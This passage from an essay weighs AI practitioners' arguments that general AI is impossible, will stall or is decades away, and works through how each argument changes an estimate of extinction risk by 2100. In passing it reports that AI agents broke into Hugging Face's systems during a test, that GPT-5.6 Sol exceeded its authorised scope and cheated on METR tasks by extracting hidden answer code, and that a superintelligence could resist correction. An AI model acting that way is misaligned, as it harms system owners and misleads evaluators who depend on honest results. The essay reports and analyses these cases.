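Even a sound proof of this kind would not rule out dangerous AI, because Ingenia's program has to act like a person. A machine that breaks into computer networks by methods no human would think of could fail her test and still do enormous damage.

### The quarrel over the word "general"

Two of the field's most prominent practitioners disagree publicly about whether even humans have general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said this on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

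Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, report that Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about the brain: given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable, much as a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

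Both can be right, since Hassabis is talking about a brain with unlimited resources and LeCun about people as they are. Neither claim settles what machines will be able to do. The two men agree more about today's machines than the exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said current systems fall short of human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). They differ more about the near future. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by May Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun was working on alternatives to language models.

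In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an investor who helped to start FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, argues that fears of AI catastrophe rest on intuitions about "intelligence", a word with no technical definition. He considers computational complexity a sounder basis for judging what AI can do. Wanting clearer terms is reasonable, but a system that can find flaws in software, deceive officials and design proteins is just as dangerous if nobody can define "intelligence".

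If a practitioner refuses to call any machine "general AI", the formula's total doesn't change, as with any other change of definition. The machines that used to count as H or S now count as N, and r_N rises to 6.24%.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones, because a system that spreads limited energy over many tasks has less for each. If AI therefore consisted of separate tools, each helpless outside its own field, many routes to catastrophe would be harder. But Goldfeder and colleagues also want systems that learn new tasks quickly, including tasks beyond any human. If a chess specialist could quickly become a better virologist than any human, its specialisation would not limit it in the way that matters for safety.

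### How certain a skeptic would have to be

If "never" is a claim about the machines themselves, the total risk falls to r_N at every time horizon. In the worked example, it falls from 6.2% to 0.2%.

Setting P(N) to exactly 1 means allowing no chance of error. Suppose instead that a skeptic is 95% confident in "never" and accepts the original inputs for the other 5%. Her estimate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6.24% = 0.19% + 0.312% = 0.502%,

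or about 0.5%. Roughly three fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that she is wrong. Other levels of confidence give these results:

| Confidence in "never" | Extinction risk by 2100 | Share that comes from the chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% | None |
| 99% | 0.26% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.50% | 62% |
| 80% | 1.41% | 89% |
| 50% | 3.22% | 97% |

The two parts are equal when the skeptic is about 97% confident. If she is less confident, most of her remaining risk comes from the possibility that she is wrong, so she has more reason to examine her argument for "never" than to refine her estimate of r_N.

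It's hard to see how the existing arguments could support 97%. A valid proof about human behaviour might, but van Rooij and colleagues' proof is about arbitrary data. Landgrebe and Smith predict that every method anyone ever tries will fail, yet their own argument allows that some physical systems already succeed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that confident claims of impossibility are a mistake because much of today's AI would have looked impossible a generation ago. That is a fair reason to be wary of hunches, but a track record can't refute a valid theorem, and they don't count the predictions of impossibility that have held up.

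Not all practitioners who say "never" rely on these arguments. Dettmers, for instance, starts from the physical nature of computation. But he too needs to rule out every route to general AI, and the estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on how completely he does so. Someone who finds "never" persuasive but leaves a one-in-five chance that engineers will find a way to build general AI arrives at 1.4%, compared with the original 6.2% and 0.2% for someone who is certain.

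## Will current deep learning level off before general intelligence?

A practitioner can accept that general AI is possible and still think that today's methods will not produce it. This is the most common of the four doubts (76% of respondents in AAAI's survey thought scaling was unlikely to be enough). LeCun is its best-known defender. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build something else. François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus have also argued that these models lack something essential, though they disagree about what is missing. Events since 2024 have weakened some of their arguments much more than others.

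### Do errors multiply over long outputs?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argues that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the length at which half of all answers fail from about 70 tokens to about 700, so a better model would still fail on longer answers. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in a slide quoted by PPC Land.

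The arithmetic of the error-compounding argument is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The third assumption matters most. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a system has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing an earlier mistake. With a 1% error rate, it is then on track about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, whether it has taken 500 steps or 50,000. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems recover in this way but reports no results.

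Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating all tokens alike. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and argue that errors elsewhere, such as a clumsy synonym, rarely matter. That alone does not make long answers reliable. At a 1% error rate, a 500-token answer has five errors on average. If these all fall among 45 important tokens, the answer is correct about 0.5% of the time, no better than if every token mattered. Long answers become reliable only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the answer does. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

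Error correction is a stronger reply. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made no mistakes, although language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks. The researchers made each move a separate task, giving the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one reply had three more votes than any other.

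Their formula shows why voting helps so much. If a single reply is correct with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the correct reply wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and repeatedly votes on each step until one answer leads by three votes, the error rate per step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The success rate on a 500-step task rises from 0.7% to more than 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting at each step.

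This result refutes the claim that errors must multiply, at least in work that people can divide into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find the steps itself. Voting also fails when most replies share the same mistake. If a research project rests on a false assumption that the model tends to repeat, taking more samples may not reveal the error.

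The evidence from theory and other experiments is mixed. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), length by itself need not reduce performance when a task earns a single mark for a correct answer, and observed errors may come from architecture, data or training rather than from next-token prediction. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. This is worse than if errors were independent, although letting the model reason before it answers reduced the effect. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for a long uninterrupted chain of reasoning, but it assumes the shrinkage that produces the decay. In the same analysis, breaking the chain into segments suppresses the decay. LeCun's formula therefore fairly describes a model that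 runs without checks, but developers no longer have to use models that way.

### Can a model learn a task it has never seen?

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire skills. A model that has seen millions of solved tax returns might complete another one perfectly and still be unable to learn the rules of a new tax. More training data would add skills but not the ability to acquire them. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* revisits an interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches.

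Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure the missing ability and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, as efficiently as they do. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to infer the rule. The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of about 95% for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

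ARC-AGI-3 is harder. It puts the solver in an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions, so the solver has to explore, work out the goal and plan. It also measures how many actions this takes. Humans can solve every game. The best model scored 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% six months later.

Astra also has a much more widely quoted score of 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its previous model, GPT-5.6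 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with those features, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from an adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Next Web adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best standard score. Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* complain that rival developers can't use the adapter.

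The 62.7% figure is clearly better for comparing different developers' models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the two runs used the same model and differed only in how much of its own thinking it could keep. The adapter result is less misleading for comparing Astra with people, because human testers also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

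Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't learn new tasks. Afifi-Sabet's remark that no model has come close on Chollet's test is hard to reconcile with either score. Some doubt is still reasonable because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and developers can practise on the public ones. Astra may be good at learning new games of a familiar kind and much worse at learning a new profession. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet and others reviewed that statement before publication.

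### Learning from experience and modelling the world

Sutton shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, a model can predict what a person would say about riding a bicycle but has not learned from trying to ride one. He also thinks such models have no goal in the world by which to judge whether they have done well.

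Reinforcement learning answers part of this objection, because it rewards a model for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. But developers do most of this training before release, and the model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Anything it learns on the job has to fit into its notes and stored conversation. Astra's results show how well this can work and how much performance can depend on it. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, but 35.2% in the standard harness with reasoning off. A model that learns a game in an hour by keeping good notes is learning from experience in some sense, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether notes could replace the years a surgeon or an engineer takes to become good at the job.

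LeCun's main complaint is that language models do not understand the world they act in. He defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of actions before taking them. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

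Astra can do so in simple settings. ARC Prize also ran it with a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, added combat rules and a model of how patrols move, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. That meets LeCun's definition, although the game was small and had exact rules.

LeCun has a better case when the data come from cameras and other sensors. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for such signals, and connects this with the fact that we don't have household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Even if he is right, general AI may still be within reach, because the term usually refers to intellectual work. A system that could run a laboratory's research programme but couldn't empty a dishwasher would count. LeCun's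 argument against general AI therefore also requires that good intellectual work depend on physical understanding, and progress in mathematics and programming suggests that a lot of it doesn't.

He supports that further claim with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Large models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that is up to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

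Bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner gains, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next, while a page of a textbook condenses years of other people's observations. People who are blind from birth develop general intelligence without any of the 100 terabytes of visual data that LeCun cites, so that quantity of visual data can't be essential. At most, LeCun has shown that text is an unusual source for a learner to rely on, and developers have already added images to the training data.

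AMI Labs is developing LeCun's alternative to language models. The Paris company launched in January 2026 and builds world models from sensor data, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Before the launch, Smith (2025) reported talks that would value it at about $3.5 billion, and it has since raised more than $1 billion. Investors evidently think LeCun might be right about world models, but their investment is much weaker evidence that language models will stall, since an investor can back both.

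### Unreliable generalisation

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has also founded AI companies, has long argued that neural networks generalise unreliably, doing well on cases that resemble their training data and failing unpredictably on others. LeCun made a similar point in the 2024 podcast. He said developers can tune a model on the 80% or so of questions that most people ask, but the remaining questions are so varied that no training could cover them. He mentioned a model that answered a question correctly in English but produced nonsense when somebody translated a few of the words into another language.

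In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra seems to be a real advance and says the key unknown is how robust its new abilities are. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended work. Some of Astra's results fit this expectation. According to Business Standard, it scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Oddly, it also scored lower with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%) in ARC Prize's standard harness.

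Unreliable generalisation could explain these figures, but so could the difficulty of the tasks, and neither office test has a human score for comparison. The figures are also weak evidence about whether progress will level off. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. If failures become rarer with each model, Marcus could be right that every current system generalises unreliably but wrong that deep learning will level off before general intelligence.

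### Limits of data and computing

LeCun's count of tokens also raises a practical problem, because developers can't keep improving the largest models by adding public text if those models have already been trained on nearly all of it. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the shortage, since a model can attempt a million mathematics problems and learn from the attempts that a checker accepts. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. In fields such as management or medicine, it may take years to tell a good decision from a bad one. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to leave AI with uneven abilities than to stop progress everywhere at once.

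Scaling laws give a different reason to expect a plateau. They describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power. The fall usually follows a power law, so each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. If error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.1, for example, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing power, and halving it again takes about a million times the original amount. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues from such laws that raising the reliability of language models to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

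That conclusion holds only if bigger models are the only way to reduce errors. In the earlier example, voting cut the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million using a few times the computing, provided the errors differ between samples. Small gains in benchmark accuracy can also matter more than they appear to. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step lets a model finish tasks ten times as long without help.

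So far, no plateau is visible in broad measures. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown told LeCun that he saw no sign of saturation, and pointed out that models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Scores therefore rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year since.

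An index of benchmarks may not show a plateau in abilities that nobody knows how to test, and developers have reasons to focus on the abilities that benchmarks cover. Still, the curve is evidence against predictions made in 2023 that the whole field would soon slow down.

### Are reasoning models the new method?

LeCun also argued in the 2024 podcast that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one with an answer of the same length. He predicted that systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from existing language models. They would search for a good answer in an abstract space of ideas before turning it into words.

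The systems arrived on time but with a different design. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out its working before it answers. It uses more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens, which it still produces one at a time. LeCun had also criticised generating many candidate answers and picking the best as horribly inefficient. He has a point about cost. Astra's two best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for the whole test, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted. But inefficient methods can still work, and computing usually gets cheaper.

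Marcus sees Astra as a vindication because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra writes them. It invented a compact notation for the games and used it to record the positions of objects, the controls and the planned order of moves. This supports the claim that symbols are useful, but not the stronger claim that engineers have to build them in, since Astra seems to have produced its notation without anyone designing it. Marcus rightly complains, however, that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works.

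Whether all this refutes the doubt depends on how broadly one defines the current paradigm. If the definition includes reasoning models, as DeepMind's does, the paradigm has achieved more than the skeptics' arguments predicted. Skeptics who count only training on more text can say they were right, but they must then accept that its replacement arrived almost immediately. Either way, P(N) should be lower than it seemed in 2023. A skeptic can resist this conclusion by arguing that neither more text nor more reasoning will remove a separate obstacle, such as learning on the job or understanding the physical world, and this is now the most defensible form of the doubt.

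### How much the doubt lowers the estimate

Suppose that such a skeptic is right and today's methods, including reasoning models, never reach general AI. Extinction risk then depends on how soon researchers find a method that does. Let λ be the yearly rate at which they might find it, constant from 2026 onwards. The probability that it has arrived by year T is

A(T) = 1 − exp(−λ(T − 2026))

In the worked example, superintelligence is three times as likely as a stall near human level, and keeping that ratio gives a risk of 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 10% = 7.75% once the method exists. If it doesn't arrive, the risk is r_N, or 0.2%. The total is therefore

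(1 − A) × 0.2% + A × 7.75%

With a 2% rate, A is 0.381 by 2050 and the total is 3.1%. By 2100, A is 0.772 and the total is 6.0%. Other rates give these results:

| Yearly rate | Years until the method is as likely as not to exist | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 139 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 69 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 35 | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 14 | 5.5% | 7.6% |

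At 2%, a practitioner who is certain that current methods will fail gives almost the same estimate for 2100 as the original example's 6.2%. At 5%, her estimate is higher than 6.2%. Her estimate falls to 1.2% only if she believes a new method is probably more than three centuries away.

It is hard to justify expecting so long a wait. LeCun said in 2024 that the necessary pieces would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to develop and combine, but also that he hoped to succeed before he retires. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. He also pointed out that AI has proved harder than expected for 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession can turn those 70 years into a crude annual rate. It estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n attempts as 1/(n + 2), which gives 1 in 72, or 1.4% a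 year, and a total of about 5% by 2100. This rate is probably too low, because the rule assumes a discovery was as likely in 1960 as in 2026, although the field now has far more researchers, computers and money.

The model also simplifies by assuming that general AI arrives on the day somebody finds the method. If development takes another ten years, the 2% rate gives a risk of 2.0% by 2050 and 5.7% by 2100. The model uses the same conditional risks for both horizons, which probably overstates the risk by 2050 because a machine built in the 2040s would have little time to do harm. Few skeptics should be certain that today's methods will fail. A skeptic who accepts the 0.2% rate but gives current methods a one-in-four chance of reaching general AI by 2100 gets a risk of 2.9% instead of 1.2%.

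### Would a new method be safer?

These figures assume that a superintelligence built by a new method is as dangerous as one built by current methods. DeepMind warns in its safety plan that a new paradigm could make many of its measures unsuitable, which is a reason to expect a higher r_S. Some safety work would carry over better than the rest. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that Astra never did. This kind of evaluation could work on any system that acts on a computer, but the training that improved Astra's behaviour might not transfer, because it was developed for a particular kind of model.

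Developers could also lose the ability to read a system's reasoning. Today's models write out at least some of their reasoning in words, even if providers hide part of it. LeCun wants future systems to plan in an abstract representation independent of any language. If he succeeds, overseers would have to decode the plan before they could check it.

There could also be less warning, because companies already own enormous data centres and could quickly scale a method that suited this hardware from a small demonstration to a very large system. LeCun instead says that AI will pass through the level of a cat or a parrot on its way to human intelligence, and that developers will add guardrails as they go. That is plausible for robots that learn about the world from video, but less so for a new method that builds on existing language models and starts with most of what those models have learned.

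LeCun also argues that his designs would be inherently safer. He agrees with critics that language models are not controllable. His alternative, objective-driven AI, searches for the output that best satisfies an objective, and developers can write guardrails, such as obeying people, into that objective. He told an audience at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous, and a system with a good world model would presumably cause fewer accidents.

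The ability to predict consequences would also help a system achieve a bad objective. In the podcast, LeCun names two ways a planning system can go wrong. Its objective may differ from what its designers wanted, or its world model may be inaccurate. Better world models fix only the second problem. He accepts that guardrails will sometimes fail, and compares the work ahead to the decades of refinement that made jet engines reliable. Engineers could study a failed engine and build a better one, but developers might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence resisted correction.

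The effect on the total can be large. With a 2% rate and a horizon of 2100, halving r_S to 5% lowers the estimate from 6.0% to 3.1%, and raising it to 15% gives 8.9%. A practitioner who puts the rate at 1% gets a total of 4.1% if new methods are as dangerous as old ones. If she also thinks the change of method would raise r_S to about 15%, her total is 6.2%, so her doubt about current methods does not bring the estimate below the original 6.0%.

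## What follows if general AI is decades away?

Some practitioners expect general AI to take decades because they think progress with current methods will level off. Others don't expect it to level off, but think it takes years to make a promising system reliable and even longer to get people to use it. Both groups question when general AI will arrive rather than whether it will. Their views therefore greatly lower estimates of extinction risk in the near term, but barely change long-term estimates unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

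### The slow climb to reliability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, gave the best-known version of the engineering argument. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, would need about ten more years of work. He compared them to an intern whom a company would want to hire, and said they fell short because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly, and couldn't remember what they were told the day before. He said people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, whereas a model starts every session from the same place.

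Andrej Karpathy found coding agents of little use when he wrote nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple ChatGPT clone. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating eight processors with his own, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. Building better AI means writing code that nobody has written before, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development. This was one reason he expected general AI to take longer.

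Another of Karpathy's reasons comes from self-driving cars, where he calls progress a "march of nines". Each step in reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on, takes the same amount of work. He reckons that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take between seven and ten years. Around 2014 he took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car and thought the problem was nearly solved, but in 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished. He thinks serious software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, though he grants that software spreads much faster than cars.

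Karpathy, the most quoted skeptic about timelines, admits that his estimate of a decade is an intuition based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions. Counted from October 2025, the estimate puts general AI at around 2035, which is fairly early, and he never claimed that it was several decades away.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and by December agents wrote about 80% of it. He said they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", although they still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he said would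 have taken a weekend three months earlier.

Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pre-training (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). By October he was describing agents that do years of expert work in weeks, though he added that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift" (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). Anthropic sells such agents, but he had changed his mind months before joining.

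His case for long timelines is therefore weaker in programming, where agents improved much faster than he expected. The complaint about learning on the job has held up better. In April 2026, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

### How fast inventions spread

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years, published a list of predictions with dates for self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that the list has held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic.

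He thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing the different speeds of research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy. Deployment can also look more complete than it is. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some sent requests for a person to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

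Brooks scores his own predictions, and he has a label for technologies that seem to have arrived but still rely on undisclosed human help. The label is reasonable, but it gives him some discretion about when to count himself wrong. He also reports a large miss. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, and he did not foresee such fast growth for a complicated physical machine. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he retired the original tables, partly because so much had gone in directions nobody expected, but he will continue the yearly updates.

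Brooks's record is better evidence about how slowly AI will change the economy than about when general AI will exist. A superintelligence could be dangerous while it runs in one company's data centre, before anyone else has adopted it. Brooks also predicts that robots' hands will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. That would delay HLMI, which includes physical work, but not general AI.

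### Expert forecasts and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting, said 2047.

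The definition is demanding. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so one stubborn occupation can delay the date for all of them. The 2050 date is also conditional. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's figures imply a chance of roughly 40% that AGI will exist by 2050. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what any one expert believes.)

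Experts' forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Karpathy mentions Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists. Computers did become very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists has grown, because the job also involves patients and a lot of messy context. Researchers have also sometimes moved their forecasts later. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 had later predicted dates in subsequent surveys.

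When recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong, they have mostly been too slow. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a partly redacted study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

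In December 2025, Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he put it in 2028 or 2029. The change doesn't show that his earlier forecast was wrong, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on computer work, especially programming, but earlier they overestimated progress on jobs that involve roads or patients. A practitioner who predicts a long wait for general AI by analogy with self-driving cars is relying on the kind of case where optimists' predictions have been least accurate.

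Even people who argue for long timelines now give fairly early dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind takes the more skeptical side against Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself so efficiently on existing computers that many years of progress happen in months. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

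### How long a task can AI finish?

METR also produces the measurement that people cite most often against long timelines. Its researchers give a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

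METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. Growth from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings within three years of GPT-4's release, or one every four to five months.

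METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, because too few of the tasks are long enough to show where a model starts failing half the time. Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way.

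The newest measurements are in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in mid-2028. To get there only in 2055, it would have to double about every four years instead. Someone who expects general AI in the 2050s must therefore believe either that progress will soon slow to less than a tenth of its present speed, or that METR's tasks are a poor guide to the work that matters.

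### Tidy tasks and messy work

Skeptics usually object to the tasks, beginning with the 50% success rate. Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. If a model is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, and it completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, it will complete 80% of those that take five hours. But it will reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of less than a minute and a half.

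Under the same assumption, the need for reliability can explain only a limited delay. Raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 99% requires a horizon 69 times as long, which is about six doublings, or two years at the current pace. Each further nine requires a horizon ten times as long and takes about 13 months. That fits Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work, but it adds only years to a forecast. To justify a delay of decades, a skeptic needs to show that progress is much slower outside METR's tasks.

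In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. He compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that agents there handle much shorter tasks than forecast. At an 80% success rate, the length of the real research tasks that agents could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

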